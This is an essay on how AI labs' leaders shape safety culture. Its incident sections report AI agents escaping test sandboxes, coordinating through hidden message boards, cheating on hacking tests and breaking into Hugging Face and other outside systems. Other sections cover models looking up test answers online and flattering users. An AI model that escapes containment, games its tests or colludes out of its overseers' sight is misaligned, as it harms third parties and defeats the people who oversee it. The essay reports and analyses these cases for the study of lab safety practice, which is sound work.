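In 2024, OpenAI's leaders set a launch date for GPT-4o and the testers had to fit their work in before it, whereas in 2026, by OpenAI's account, a test result moved Astra's date. An employee who was there for both would have some reason to think that testing now mattered more. But equally careful leaders might have made both decisions, because nobody expected GPT-4o to fail, while Astra could break into well-protected systems. The public also knows about GPT-4o's testing mainly from unhappy insiders and about Astra's mainly from OpenAI, and Astra's testers might describe a less orderly process.

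### Moonshot removes the hacking data

The Chinese lab Moonshot AI faced a harder version of the same decision in October 2026 because it planned to publish the weights of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Weights are the files that let anyone run and modify a model on their own computers. Once people have downloaded them, the developer can't recall the model, add safeguards or see who is using it.

Moonshot noticed that the model was getting better at hacking during training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

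One test gave Kimi K3.1 Pro recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux operating system, and counted how often it could build a working attack within three attempts. A version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version on 81%. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released version was still very good at hacking. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, succeeded on only 33.3%.

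Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By this standard, 81% was low enough, because the company judged that closed models already on the market were better at hacking. It also argued that open models help defenders check old software that rarely gets a security review. However, the standard allows more dangerous models every time a competitor releases one, so it sets no fixed limit on how capable Moonshot's models can become.

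Outside pressure might explain the decision as well as conscience does. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that, a week before the launch, China proposed export controls on AI tools for creating malware and finding software flaws. The proposal probably came too late to be the cause, since Moonshot had to remove the data before training ended, but the company may have known what was coming. Kimi K3 had also brought Moonshot unwelcome attention. British and American government institutes tested the model's hacking skills in July, and in August it drew scrutiny for escaping a test environment to look up the answers online.

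The cuts seem to have done Moonshot little commercial harm. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro still beat Astra on a demanding coding test, 65.7% to 58.2%. An employee judging how much the leaders cared about misuse would want to know whether anyone had proposed removing more, and what happened to the proposal. Neither is public. But Moonshot's researchers do know how much hacking ability their leaders agreed to give up, because the company trained a version without the cuts for comparison.

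## How do leaders react when a model fails, and what do staff learn?

Leaders can plan a launch for months, but when a model fails they may have only hours to react. In Schein's terms, a failure is a critical incident if it is serious enough that staff watch how leaders respond and learn from that response. Employees can learn most of what they need from five questions.

1. Whom do leaders blame? If they punish whoever made the mistake, the next person may hide one. Ken Olsen forgave bad results at Digital but threatened to fire managers who lied, which gave people a reason to report bad news.
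2. What do they disclose? Employees often know what happened, so they can tell what an official account leaves out.
3. What do they stop? Halting a single test is cheap. Halting the training of the next big model can cost a lab weeks in a race with its rivals.
4. What do they change for good? A new rule achieves little if people drop it once journalists lose interest.
5. What happens to early warnings? If leaders want to know why nobody acted on one, employees have a reason to give another.

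### Three warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI was using 898 exercises to measure how well its models could hack, on computers that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet. Its models had never solved 198 of the exercises, and some were impossible. Agents that got stuck began leaving each other messages in a shared store of software packages. They reached the internet through the same store and attacked Hugging Face while looking for a way to cheat. METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, estimates in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack.

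Employees had noticed parts of this well before the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report date the attack to July 11 to 13.

| Date | What people at OpenAI noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Nothing that stopped the activity |
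| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5 | The software store had crashed, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | Rebuilt the store, removed shared passwords and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged more unusual activity | Stopped the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

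The agents were back on the internet a day after testing resumed. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had been attacked. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI says that the monitoring system it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be true, but an alert had already reached people on June 27, two weeks before the attack, and they investigated it and correctly worked out what was going on. OpenAI had the information it needed, but nobody thought it justified stopping a test.

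The on-call staff may have had a sensible reason for letting the activity continue. A test of hacking skill produces a lot of alarming-looking behavior, and they probably believed the agents were still contained. They may also have felt that they would need a very good reason to interrupt researchers' work, but that nobody would ask them to justify letting it continue. Under OpenAI's new rule, responders in the most severe cases must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

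The May sighting is harder to interpret because OpenAI hasn't said whether the team told anyone else. If the team reported it and a manager ignored them, they have learned that speaking up is pointless. If they thought it was too minor to report, the problem was that nobody had taught them what to look for. The company does say that the leaders who handled the July 5 crash didn't understand the importance of the message board, so what some employees already knew didn't reach the people who needed it.

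Others at OpenAI handled a similar problem better. In a separate post that July, OpenAI described a new model that often kept looking for ways out of its sandbox, where earlier models would have stopped and asked the user. The company paused internal use of the model to build new safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, praised the pause and the detailed disclosure, though he thought the underlying misbehavior remained unsolved. Two groups in one company can evidently set different limits on what they will accept, as Joanne Martin would have expected.

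### What OpenAI told the public

OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21, a day after making the connection. In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident" and said its own security team had discovered the activity. It did not mention the earlier warnings. The investigation was two days old, so the people who wrote the statement may not have known about the warnings, but anyone from the team that saw the message board in May would have noticed the omission.

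OpenAI filled that gap on August 26. It wrote in its blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the longer technical report it wrote only that they "could have". It blamed weaknesses in how it passed on warnings and did not single out an employee in either account. This was probably the right choice. If it had fired the person who let the test continue on June 27, other responders might have become quicker to stop a test but slower to admit that they had seen a problem and misjudged it.

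OpenAI also voluntarily invited outsiders in. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at its offices. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. They had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI asked them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. It gave them more than a thousand complete records of agents' actions and reasoning.

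Jackson and Ford (2026) thought this was nowhere near enough. In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, they object that OpenAI chose the investigators and decided what they could see. The investigators could not use the unreleased model behind 95% of the agents. They also had so much material that they relied on AI models to read most of it. One of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. METR acknowledged that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their wording decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

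For understanding culture, the most important limit is METR's scope. METR concentrated on how the agents behaved between July 7 and 13. It did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned repairs, or the May sighting, which came too early to be included. So outsiders have checked what the models did, but the public has only OpenAI's account of how its employees and managers handled the warnings.

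OpenAI was slower to disclose some other incidents. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that in June, OpenAI's agents used a German wiki to pass on messages, including advice on getting around their restrictions. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* quotes OpenAI as saying that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting such behavior. Also in June, an agent got past the restrictions on an Australian government health statistics website, and the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI may not have known about every case at the time, since it spent the following months reviewing old activity. But its prompt disclosure in July is weaker evidence of openness than it seems, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public.

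### The two pauses

After the attack, OpenAI halted any research run in which its most advanced models could execute code or use the internet, then let runs resume one at a time. By July 25 it had stopped all work with the model mainly responsible. On August 18 it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to "great cost and delays" to research. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused development over safety.

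Researchers would have noticed this even without an announcement, because they couldn't run their experiments. Some of the company's engineers had also moved to security work. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mia Glaese, who leads safety at OpenAI, said two days later that it was "very far from everything running back to normal".

The reason for the pause is less clear. OpenAI named two, the Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability, and its safety framework required it to slow down for the second. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the attack had made them more urgent. Employees could therefore see the pause as leaders responding to a mistake or following their own rules. Either lesson would be reassuring, but OpenAI didn't help staff tell which was right.

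On September 12, Altman also promised that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He was under heavy pressure to offer something, because the attack had contributed to an Anthropic researcher's public resignation and politicians were calling for a halt to AI development. He did not specify what evaluators would be allowed to examine. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had asked companies to log every incident of this kind and submit the most serious ones to an independent investigation of their causes. Such an investigation could cover the decisions of June 27 as well as the agents' behavior. Two of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in early October had worked on the Hugging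 Face investigation.

The new safeguards had their first serious test on September 20. A research model in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filters and asked a public chatbot a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

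For the second time, the alert worked but the company had trouble stopping a run. The person who acknowledged the alert may have assumed that the run had already been shut down automatically. Even so, the company had just told its responders to pause within half an hour, and it took five times that long.

OpenAI's leaders reacted much more strongly than anyone had in June. They permanently stopped the affected run and paused all training, evaluation and tool use for the company's most capable models until October 1. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case, the written argument that the run was safe, had assumed the model could not reach the live internet.

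The September escape did far less harm than the attack on Hugging Face, yet OpenAI stopped more work in response. Judging by its leaders' reactions, OpenAI's idea of a crisis had changed a great deal in three months. Outside pressure surely explains some of the change. The Senate was investigating the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI announced the pause within hours of disclosing that its agents had misused other people's access keys to get data from the Census Bureau. An employee can't easily tell whether the leaders would have stopped everything for the same escape without that pressure.

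### Anthropic's incident

About a week after OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models had also broken into real computer systems during tests. TechSpot reports that they hacked three organizations and describes this as an escape from the test environment. However, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) explains that the models did not technically escape, because Anthropic had accidentally given them internet access.

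The difference affects what employees might learn. If a model defeats a barrier, engineers will probably conclude that they need a better barrier. If somebody left the barrier open, they may conclude that they only need to be more careful, and pay less attention to the fact that the models went through it and attacked strangers. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) reports that Meta disclosed a similar incident in August and attributed it to a mistake by an independent testing company. This explanation may be accurate, but it gives Meta's own staff even less to reconsider.

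Anthropic and Meta discovered their breaches after OpenAI had revealed its own. They deserve credit for finding and disclosing them, but like OpenAI, they had not recognized what was happening at the time.

Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards. OpenAI later paused some of its training. Jackson and Ford criticized Anthropic for not responding to OpenAI's announcement, since Anthropic had called in June for a temporary halt to AI development. Their complaint about consistency is fair, but the two companies were in different positions. OpenAI had a model that might have crossed the highest threshold in its safety framework, and its agents had worked together on the attack for days. To judge Anthropic by the same standard,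 we would need to know whether its employees had also seen early signs and, if so, what happened when they did.

By September, Anthropic was promising to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". This is an espoused value, and at least one researcher who heard it while working there still resigned.

### Flattery, Grok and Gemini

Most failures at AI labs are much less dramatic, and they usually reach the public through a product. Leaders handled blame differently in three of these failures.

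OpenAI took responsibility for the flattering version of GPT-4o in stages. On April 27, 2025, two days after the release, Altman publicly called the chatbot's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". In its first explanation, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback from users. OpenAI was more candid in a second explanation on May 2, admitting that launching the update despite its testers' doubts "was the wrong call".

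OpenAI publicly admitted that its leaders had overruled colleagues who turned out to be right, something companies rarely do. The members of the Model Behavior team could take this, along with the new rule that such concerns can stop an update, as a sign that their judgment would count for more next time. OpenAI did not name the people who made the decision. Those who objected were still proved right only after they had been overruled and the company had been publicly embarrassed.

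xAI has tended to attribute failures of its chatbot, Grok, to unauthorized changes rather than to its leadership. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok had instructions to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". In May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. xAI again blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions. It promised to publish the instructions, require a review before anyone altered them, and have staff monitor the chatbot around the clock.

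Two months later, Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, apologized for the "horrific behavior", and traced it to an update that instructed Grok, among other things, not to be afraid to offend politically correct people. Musk said Grok had been too compliant and too eager to please users. xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, the day after the posts.

Some of these explanations may be true. A single employee can change a chatbot's instructions, particularly at a company with no review process. But Musk had publicly complained that Grok repeated the views of mainstream media and had promised to fix it. An engineer who wrote a provocative instruction could reasonably have thought that Musk would approve. When leaders encourage a kind of behavior and then describe its result as a technical fault, they send the kind of mixed signal Schein described, and staff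 are likely to keep doing what was encouraged.

Around the start of 2026, people used Grok to produce sexualized pictures of real women and, in some cases, children. Musk at first joked about the trend, then warned that users who made illegal content would face consequences. X, xAI's sister company, limited some image generation to paying customers. It blocked edits showing real people in revealing clothes only after regulators in several countries intervened. CNN reported that in the weeks before the trend, Musk had complained to staff about restrictions on Grok's image generator, and that three members of xAI's small safety team had left around that time.

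Google's best-known failure of this kind came in February 2024, when its Gemini chatbot drew historically absurd pictures, including Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from the Second World War. Within days, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained that engineers had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for cases where this made no sense. In a memo to staff, Sundar Pichai called the results "completely unacceptable" and promised to improve testing and the launch process. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said that the company had "definitely messed up", mostly because it had not tested thoroughly.

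Google's leaders didn't blame a rogue employee, and they were willing to leave the image feature off. Demis Hassabis expected it to return within a few weeks, but it took about six months. The delay looks like a sacrifice, though the pictures had embarrassed the company so badly that bringing the feature back early might have done more harm than waiting.

### What employees say they learned

Nearly everything above about what staff learned is inference. OpenAI's on-call staff might reasonably have drawn those lessons from June 27, but nobody has published interviews with them, and the company has released no employee surveys from before and after the attack.

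In July, after the attack became public, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition to slow development so that safety could catch up. This shows that many insiders took the attack as a warning about the speed of the whole industry, but not what they thought of their own leaders' response. Some may have signed because they distrusted their company, and others because they believed its leaders would agree with them.

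Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, concluded after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic that both cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. His view is valuable because he saw both companies from the inside, but people who resign in protest are by definition those whom the leaders' response failed to convince.

At a company-wide OpenAI meeting in September, Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause together with rival labs (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). The three researchers OpenAI dismissed the following month later urged it to keep working with outside investigators, and an unnamed research leader told staff in a memo that the company strongly agreed. Both sides endorsed the same policy in writing but disagreed completely about whether the company was following it.

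Two former xAI employees spoke to The Verge in early 2026. One called safety "a dead org" at the company, and the other said that Musk saw safety as a form of censorship and was trying to make the model more unhinged. Both are anonymous, but their account fits Musk's public statements. It is also what Schein's theory would predict for people who had watched several failures and heard each time that the cause lay elsewhere.

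### After attention moves on

Several of the fixes that companies made in 2024 and 2025 have since failed. In May 2025, xAI promised to review changes to Grok's instructions, but by July the review had either missed the instructions that led to the "MechaHitler" posts or not covered them. xAI did keep its promise to publish the instructions, which takes little effort and lets outsiders notice a bad one.

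Pichai promised a better launch process in February 2024. That May, Google added AI-written summaries to its search results, and some of them included advice to put glue on pizza or eat a small rock every day. A different group had built the summaries, so the people who had learned the most from the failure of Gemini's pictures may have done little work on them.

OpenAI's changes after the flattery episode also applied only to launches, where they gave testers more power to object. A year later, employees noticed something wrong with models that were still in training or testing, and the promise to listen to testers did not cover that case. Companies tend to fix the process that failed last time, but the next failure often starts somewhere else. A culture in Schein's sense would carry over to new situations, because employees who have absorbed the assumption that odd behavior is worth stopping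 for don't need a rule for each one.

The repairs of 2026 are too recent to judge in the same way. OpenAI now discloses incidents faster. It took about three months to admit that staff had seen the message board in May, but it published its account of the September escape within a week. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposes requiring researchers to document why a major training run is safe before continuing it, though it calls full safety cases an aspiration. In November the company introduced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the most advanced models now train without live internet access, and staff can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

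A faster switch solves the problem of September 20, when people wanted to stop the run and the machinery failed. It would not have helped on June 27, when people understood what was happening and chose to let it continue. Whether staff would now choose differently will depend on how managers treat responders who halt an expensive run over a false alarm. If a manager thanks them, their colleagues will probably stop the next run too. If the responders spend the following week explaining the delay to annoyed researchers, staff could learn to find reasons not to use the 30-minute rule, even while it remains official policy.

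## How much compute and how many people does safety work get?

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave up weeks of training and put more people on security. Emergencies like that are rare, though, and employees probably learn more from the compute and staff that safety teams get in an ordinary quarter. Outsiders know little about those budgets. The best-documented case is a promise OpenAI made in 2023 and, by most accounts, did not keep.

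### How a lab divides its chips

Leaders first have to split a lab's compute between running existing models for customers and developing new ones. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in 2025 that Altman and the head of the products business decide this split, and that research leaders then divide their share among projects. He called the process "pain and suffering" because people keep proposing good ideas that need more chips.

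Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that leaders at OpenAI reviewed a research team's compute budget every quarter. Between reviews, the team could ask for extra "flex" capacity to start a new project.

Researchers notice their team's share of compute every day. An experiment that takes one day on 64 chips takes about eight days on 8 chips. A researcher with few chips waits longer for each answer and tries fewer ideas, and after a while she may stop proposing ideas that need a lot of compute. She can tell roughly how much priority her team gets without seeing the budget.

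A budget reveals more about leaders' priorities than a promise does, because to give a safety team more chips, leaders have to refuse them to another team, whose members will want to know why.

### Four measures of the same lab

Suppose a lab uses 1,000 units of compute, with 600 going to serving customers, 200 to training its next big model and 200 to research experiments. Safety teams use 40 of the research units, and 60 of the lab's 500 researchers work on safety. Over a year, leaders grant 10 of the safety teams' 50 requests for extra compute and 70 of the other teams' 100 requests.

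| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of total compute | Safety teams' compute with everything the lab uses | 4% |
| Share of research compute | Safety teams' compute with all compute for research experiments | 20% |
| Headcount share | Safety researchers with all researchers | 12% |
| Requests granted | Safety teams' successful requests with all the requests they made | 20% (other teams: 70%) |

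The lab could truthfully say that a fifth of its research compute goes to safety, and a critic who put the figure at 4% would also be right. Its safety researchers have more compute per person than their colleagues, 0.67 units against 0.36. But leaders turn down four out of five of their requests, and the researchers would probably notice that most.

Teams can distort the last measure by changing what they ask for. A team that expects a refusal may stop asking, which makes its success rate look better. Another may ask for twice what it needs, as the product lines at Digital Equipment did when they ordered from manufacturing.

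### The Superalignment pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder, led it with Jan Leike. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Leike tweeted that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The announcement was also a job advertisement, so some researchers may have joined partly because of the promise.

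Within a year, OpenAI had disbanded the team. Six people familiar with its work told Kahn that it had never received anything close to 20%, and that leaders routinely refused its flex requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. In December 2023 the team published experiments on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

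All six sources were anonymous, and people close to a team tend to take its side. But Leike supported their account under his own name. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was reassigning them.

The pledge was vague enough that OpenAI could interpret it in many ways. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the compute in the fourth year. OpenAI had also promised the compute to the problem rather than to the team, and expected "many teams" to contribute, so it could have counted work done elsewhere in the company toward the pledge.

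The 20% also applied only to compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which soon became a small part of its total. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, has said the company's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025. If "secured" meant the capacity OpenAI had in 2023, 5% of it would have been about 0.5% of the 2025 total, and the full 20% about 2%. These shares would be larger if the pledge included chips on order.

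Under the most favorable reading, OpenAI still has until July 2027 to provide most of the compute, with or without the team. It has published no figures showing that it is doing so.

It is also hard to tell how unusual the refusals were. Chips were scarce, and leaders presumably refused other teams too. If they refused most requests from every team, they weren't singling out safety research, which is a reasonable defense against a charge of hostility. But it is a weak defense against a charge of breaking a promise, because a team with dedicated compute shouldn't have to compete for it.

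The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman with Sutskever's support and then had to take him back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start.

Employees would have learned different things from these two versions. If the team was always short of compute, the leaders had probably never meant to give up so much. If the shortage mostly followed the failed firing, staff could conclude that a safety team's budget depends on how well its leader gets on with the chief executive.

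OpenAI folded the team's work into its wider research, as Goldman (2024) reported. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw a case for this but thought critics had good reason to doubt that safety would get enough priority. The change also made safety researchers harder to count.

### Who left in 2024

Fortune (2024) named eight researchers who followed Sutskever and Leike out of OpenAI by that August, including John Schulman, another co-founder. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April, told the magazine that about 30 people had once worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that about 16 remained.

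At the end of 2024, OpenAI also dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. Rosie Campbell, a member of the team, testified in court in May 2026 that she left because she saw no opportunity at OpenAI to focus on the work she wanted to do, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The same report dates the end of Superalignment to late 2024, but news reports from May 2024 show that OpenAI had already disbanded it.

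Nearly half the group left, which is a large share, but AI researchers change jobs often, and nobody has published the departure rate for OpenAI's capabilities researchers over the same months. Some of those who left continued the same work elsewhere. Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic, a competitor whose safety research benefited.

### OpenAI in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new safety monitoring system uses about 20% as much compute as running the models it monitors, though this varies a lot between tasks. Such figures are rarely published. The system covers reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI will not bill customers for the extra compute, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026).

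This 20% applies only to the compute used for work that needs monitoring, so it differs from the 20% in the Superalignment pledge. If 30% of a lab's compute goes to such work, adding 20% to that part raises the lab's total compute use by 6%. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of its work the system covers, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real numbers.

The monitoring is still a sacrifice for OpenAI, whose operating loss had just widened from $9.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $12.3 billion in the second, according to figures that investors gave reporters. Superalignment needed someone powerful to argue for its chips at every review, but once monitoring is compulsory, any researcher who wants to train a model with tools has to devote resources to it, whether or not she cares about safety.

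*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described a wider shift of resources toward safety that month. Constantin reports that OpenAI ran smaller training runs to test its safeguards while its largest planned run was on hold. The Information reported in September that OpenAI had temporarily reassigned 25% of its production engineers to security. Like Anthropic's transfers before the launch of Fable 5, the reassignment was hard for colleagues to miss, and it probably slowed some product work while the company was under pressure to increase sales.

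But not all security work is safety work, since keeping thieves out mainly protects the company's own secrets. OpenAI hasn't said how the engineers divided their time between that and keeping the model off the internet, which protects the public from it.

The timing could also have taught employees that their leaders responded to a public attack and not to employees' own warnings. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some had raised concerns about security practices even before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Those employees might still have been glad that help had arrived.

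If Schein was right that consistency matters more than intensity, what happens after the engineers return to their usual jobs also matters. In November, OpenAI was planning another internal "security sprint", in which researchers from the company Cathedral would use OpenAI's models to probe its defenses. Staff could learn from regular sprints that security always matters, or that it matters only for a few weeks at a time.

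OpenAI's safety headcount is harder to establish than its spending. In July 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported that a single executive would take over both research and safety. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assesses models for catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). In October, the company fired three more safety researchers, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026).

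### The other four labs

There is less to go on elsewhere, and most of the available numbers lack a baseline.

Anthropic doubled its safeguards staff for Fable 5 but hasn't said how many people it had before or after. In August, it told reporters that it did not need to slow down the way OpenAI had. Jacob Coxon, one of its researchers, resigned with a public warning in 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led its research on safeguards, had done the same in February of that year.

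Google DeepMind researchers wrote in August 2024 that their AGI safety and alignment team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. The team had nearly doubled in about twenty months, which suggests real support from the lab's leaders. But readers can't tell whether its share of the lab's staff rose without knowing the team's size and how fast the rest of the lab was growing.

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in 2023 and moved most of its members to the generative AI group. In October 2025 it cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, without saying how many involved safety. It also replaced some of its product risk reviewers with automated checks, though much of their work concerned privacy rather than the dangers of advanced models.

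xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, according to the Washington Post. Since three members of its safety staff left around the start of 2026, it may have lost most of the team, unless it had hired more people by then. Three departures would hardly change the headcount share at a lab with a hundred safety researchers.

### Is a small share a sign of neglect?

Because safety and capabilities work overlap, the share of a lab's resources that goes to safety depends on which projects the lab counts as safety. In 2023, OpenAI's main bet on safety was the Superalignment team's plan to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one and have it work on controlling more powerful AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a similar goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but the company expects this one to speed up AI research in general and points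 out that it could also do safety research. OpenAI could report a small or a huge safety budget depending on whether it counted this project as safety.

A lab could avoid much of this problem by reporting the overlapping work separately. Readers could then ask whether the lab would have paid for each project anyway to improve its products. If so, the project may still make models safer, but it is weak evidence that leaders will give something up for safety.

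Some safety research also needs very little compute. A researcher who designs a test for flattery, or reads through what an agent did during an experiment, may need more colleagues rather than more chips. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, so a Superalignment team of 25 would have been about 3% of the staff. A leader could honestly have doubted that such a small team could make good use of the promised 20% of the compute. But the team kept asking for more than it had, so it evidently had experiments to run. If the leaders thought those experiments were a waste of compute, they could have revised the promise openly.

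A safety team's share can also shrink while its compute grows. A lawyer cross-examining Campbell asked whether she understood that developing AI takes massive amounts of compute, like the compute OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. A company that makes money from its products can buy more chips for every team. Three percent of OpenAI's 2025 capacity would have been more than 20% of its 2023 capacity. This growth is a good argument about how much safety research gets done, but a less convincing one about priorities, because researchers will compare their budget with other teams' budgets.

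Leaders can also raise the reported total by changing labels. A lab that moved its spam filtering and account protection into a safety division might double its safety headcount without anyone doing new work. Team names are generally a poor guide to what teams do. OpenAI had a Mission Alignment team of six or seven people until early 2026, but its job was mainly to explain the company's mission to staff and the public. A lab's figures would be most useful if it published its definition of safety work first and kept to it for several years.

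### The missing figures

None of the five labs is known to publish any of the following:

- the share of its total compute, or of its research compute, that safety work receives
- how many of safety teams' requests for compute its leaders grant, compared with other teams' requests
- how many people work mainly on safety, under a definition that stays the same from year to year
- how many of those people leave each year, compared with the rest of its researchers

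Labs have a reasonable excuse for keeping their total compute secret, since rivals could use it to guess the size of their next model. That excuse doesn't apply to the share of compute requests they grant. A lab that announced it had granted 60% of its safety teams' requests and 65% of everyone else's would reveal almost nothing about its chips, and its own researchers would have a good idea whether the numbers were true.

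## Who gets hired, paid, promoted and listened to?

A lab can employ many safety researchers and still show its staff, through its promotions, that safety work is a poor career. A new researcher rarely knows exactly how her managers decide whom to promote, but she can see who has just become a director, and colleagues will tell her why. If the reason is usually that the person made a model much better at coding, she has a good reason to ask for a coding project. Newcomers may later study her career in the same way.

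Hiring shapes culture even earlier, because interviewers decide which opinions enter the company, and the people they let in soon interview others. This matters most at labs that grow quickly. 宁 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, quotes estimates by People in AI that Anthropic's pool of researchers grew by about 150% and that its median researcher had been there for only 0.8 years. Half of the researchers had therefore had little time to learn from Anthropic's leaders and probably brought many of their beliefs with them.

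### If the stock went to zero

Anthropic tests candidates' values in a separate culture interview with an employee nominated for the task. *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews* (Mills, 2026) reports that candidates must describe a moral quandary they have faced. One applicant also had to say how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Interviewers choose from suggested questions, so other applicants remember a milder version about losing revenue.

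Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, has said the company has held culture interviews since it was founded. Two former employees told Mills that the question about money was added later. According to another source, Dario Amodei has wondered whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

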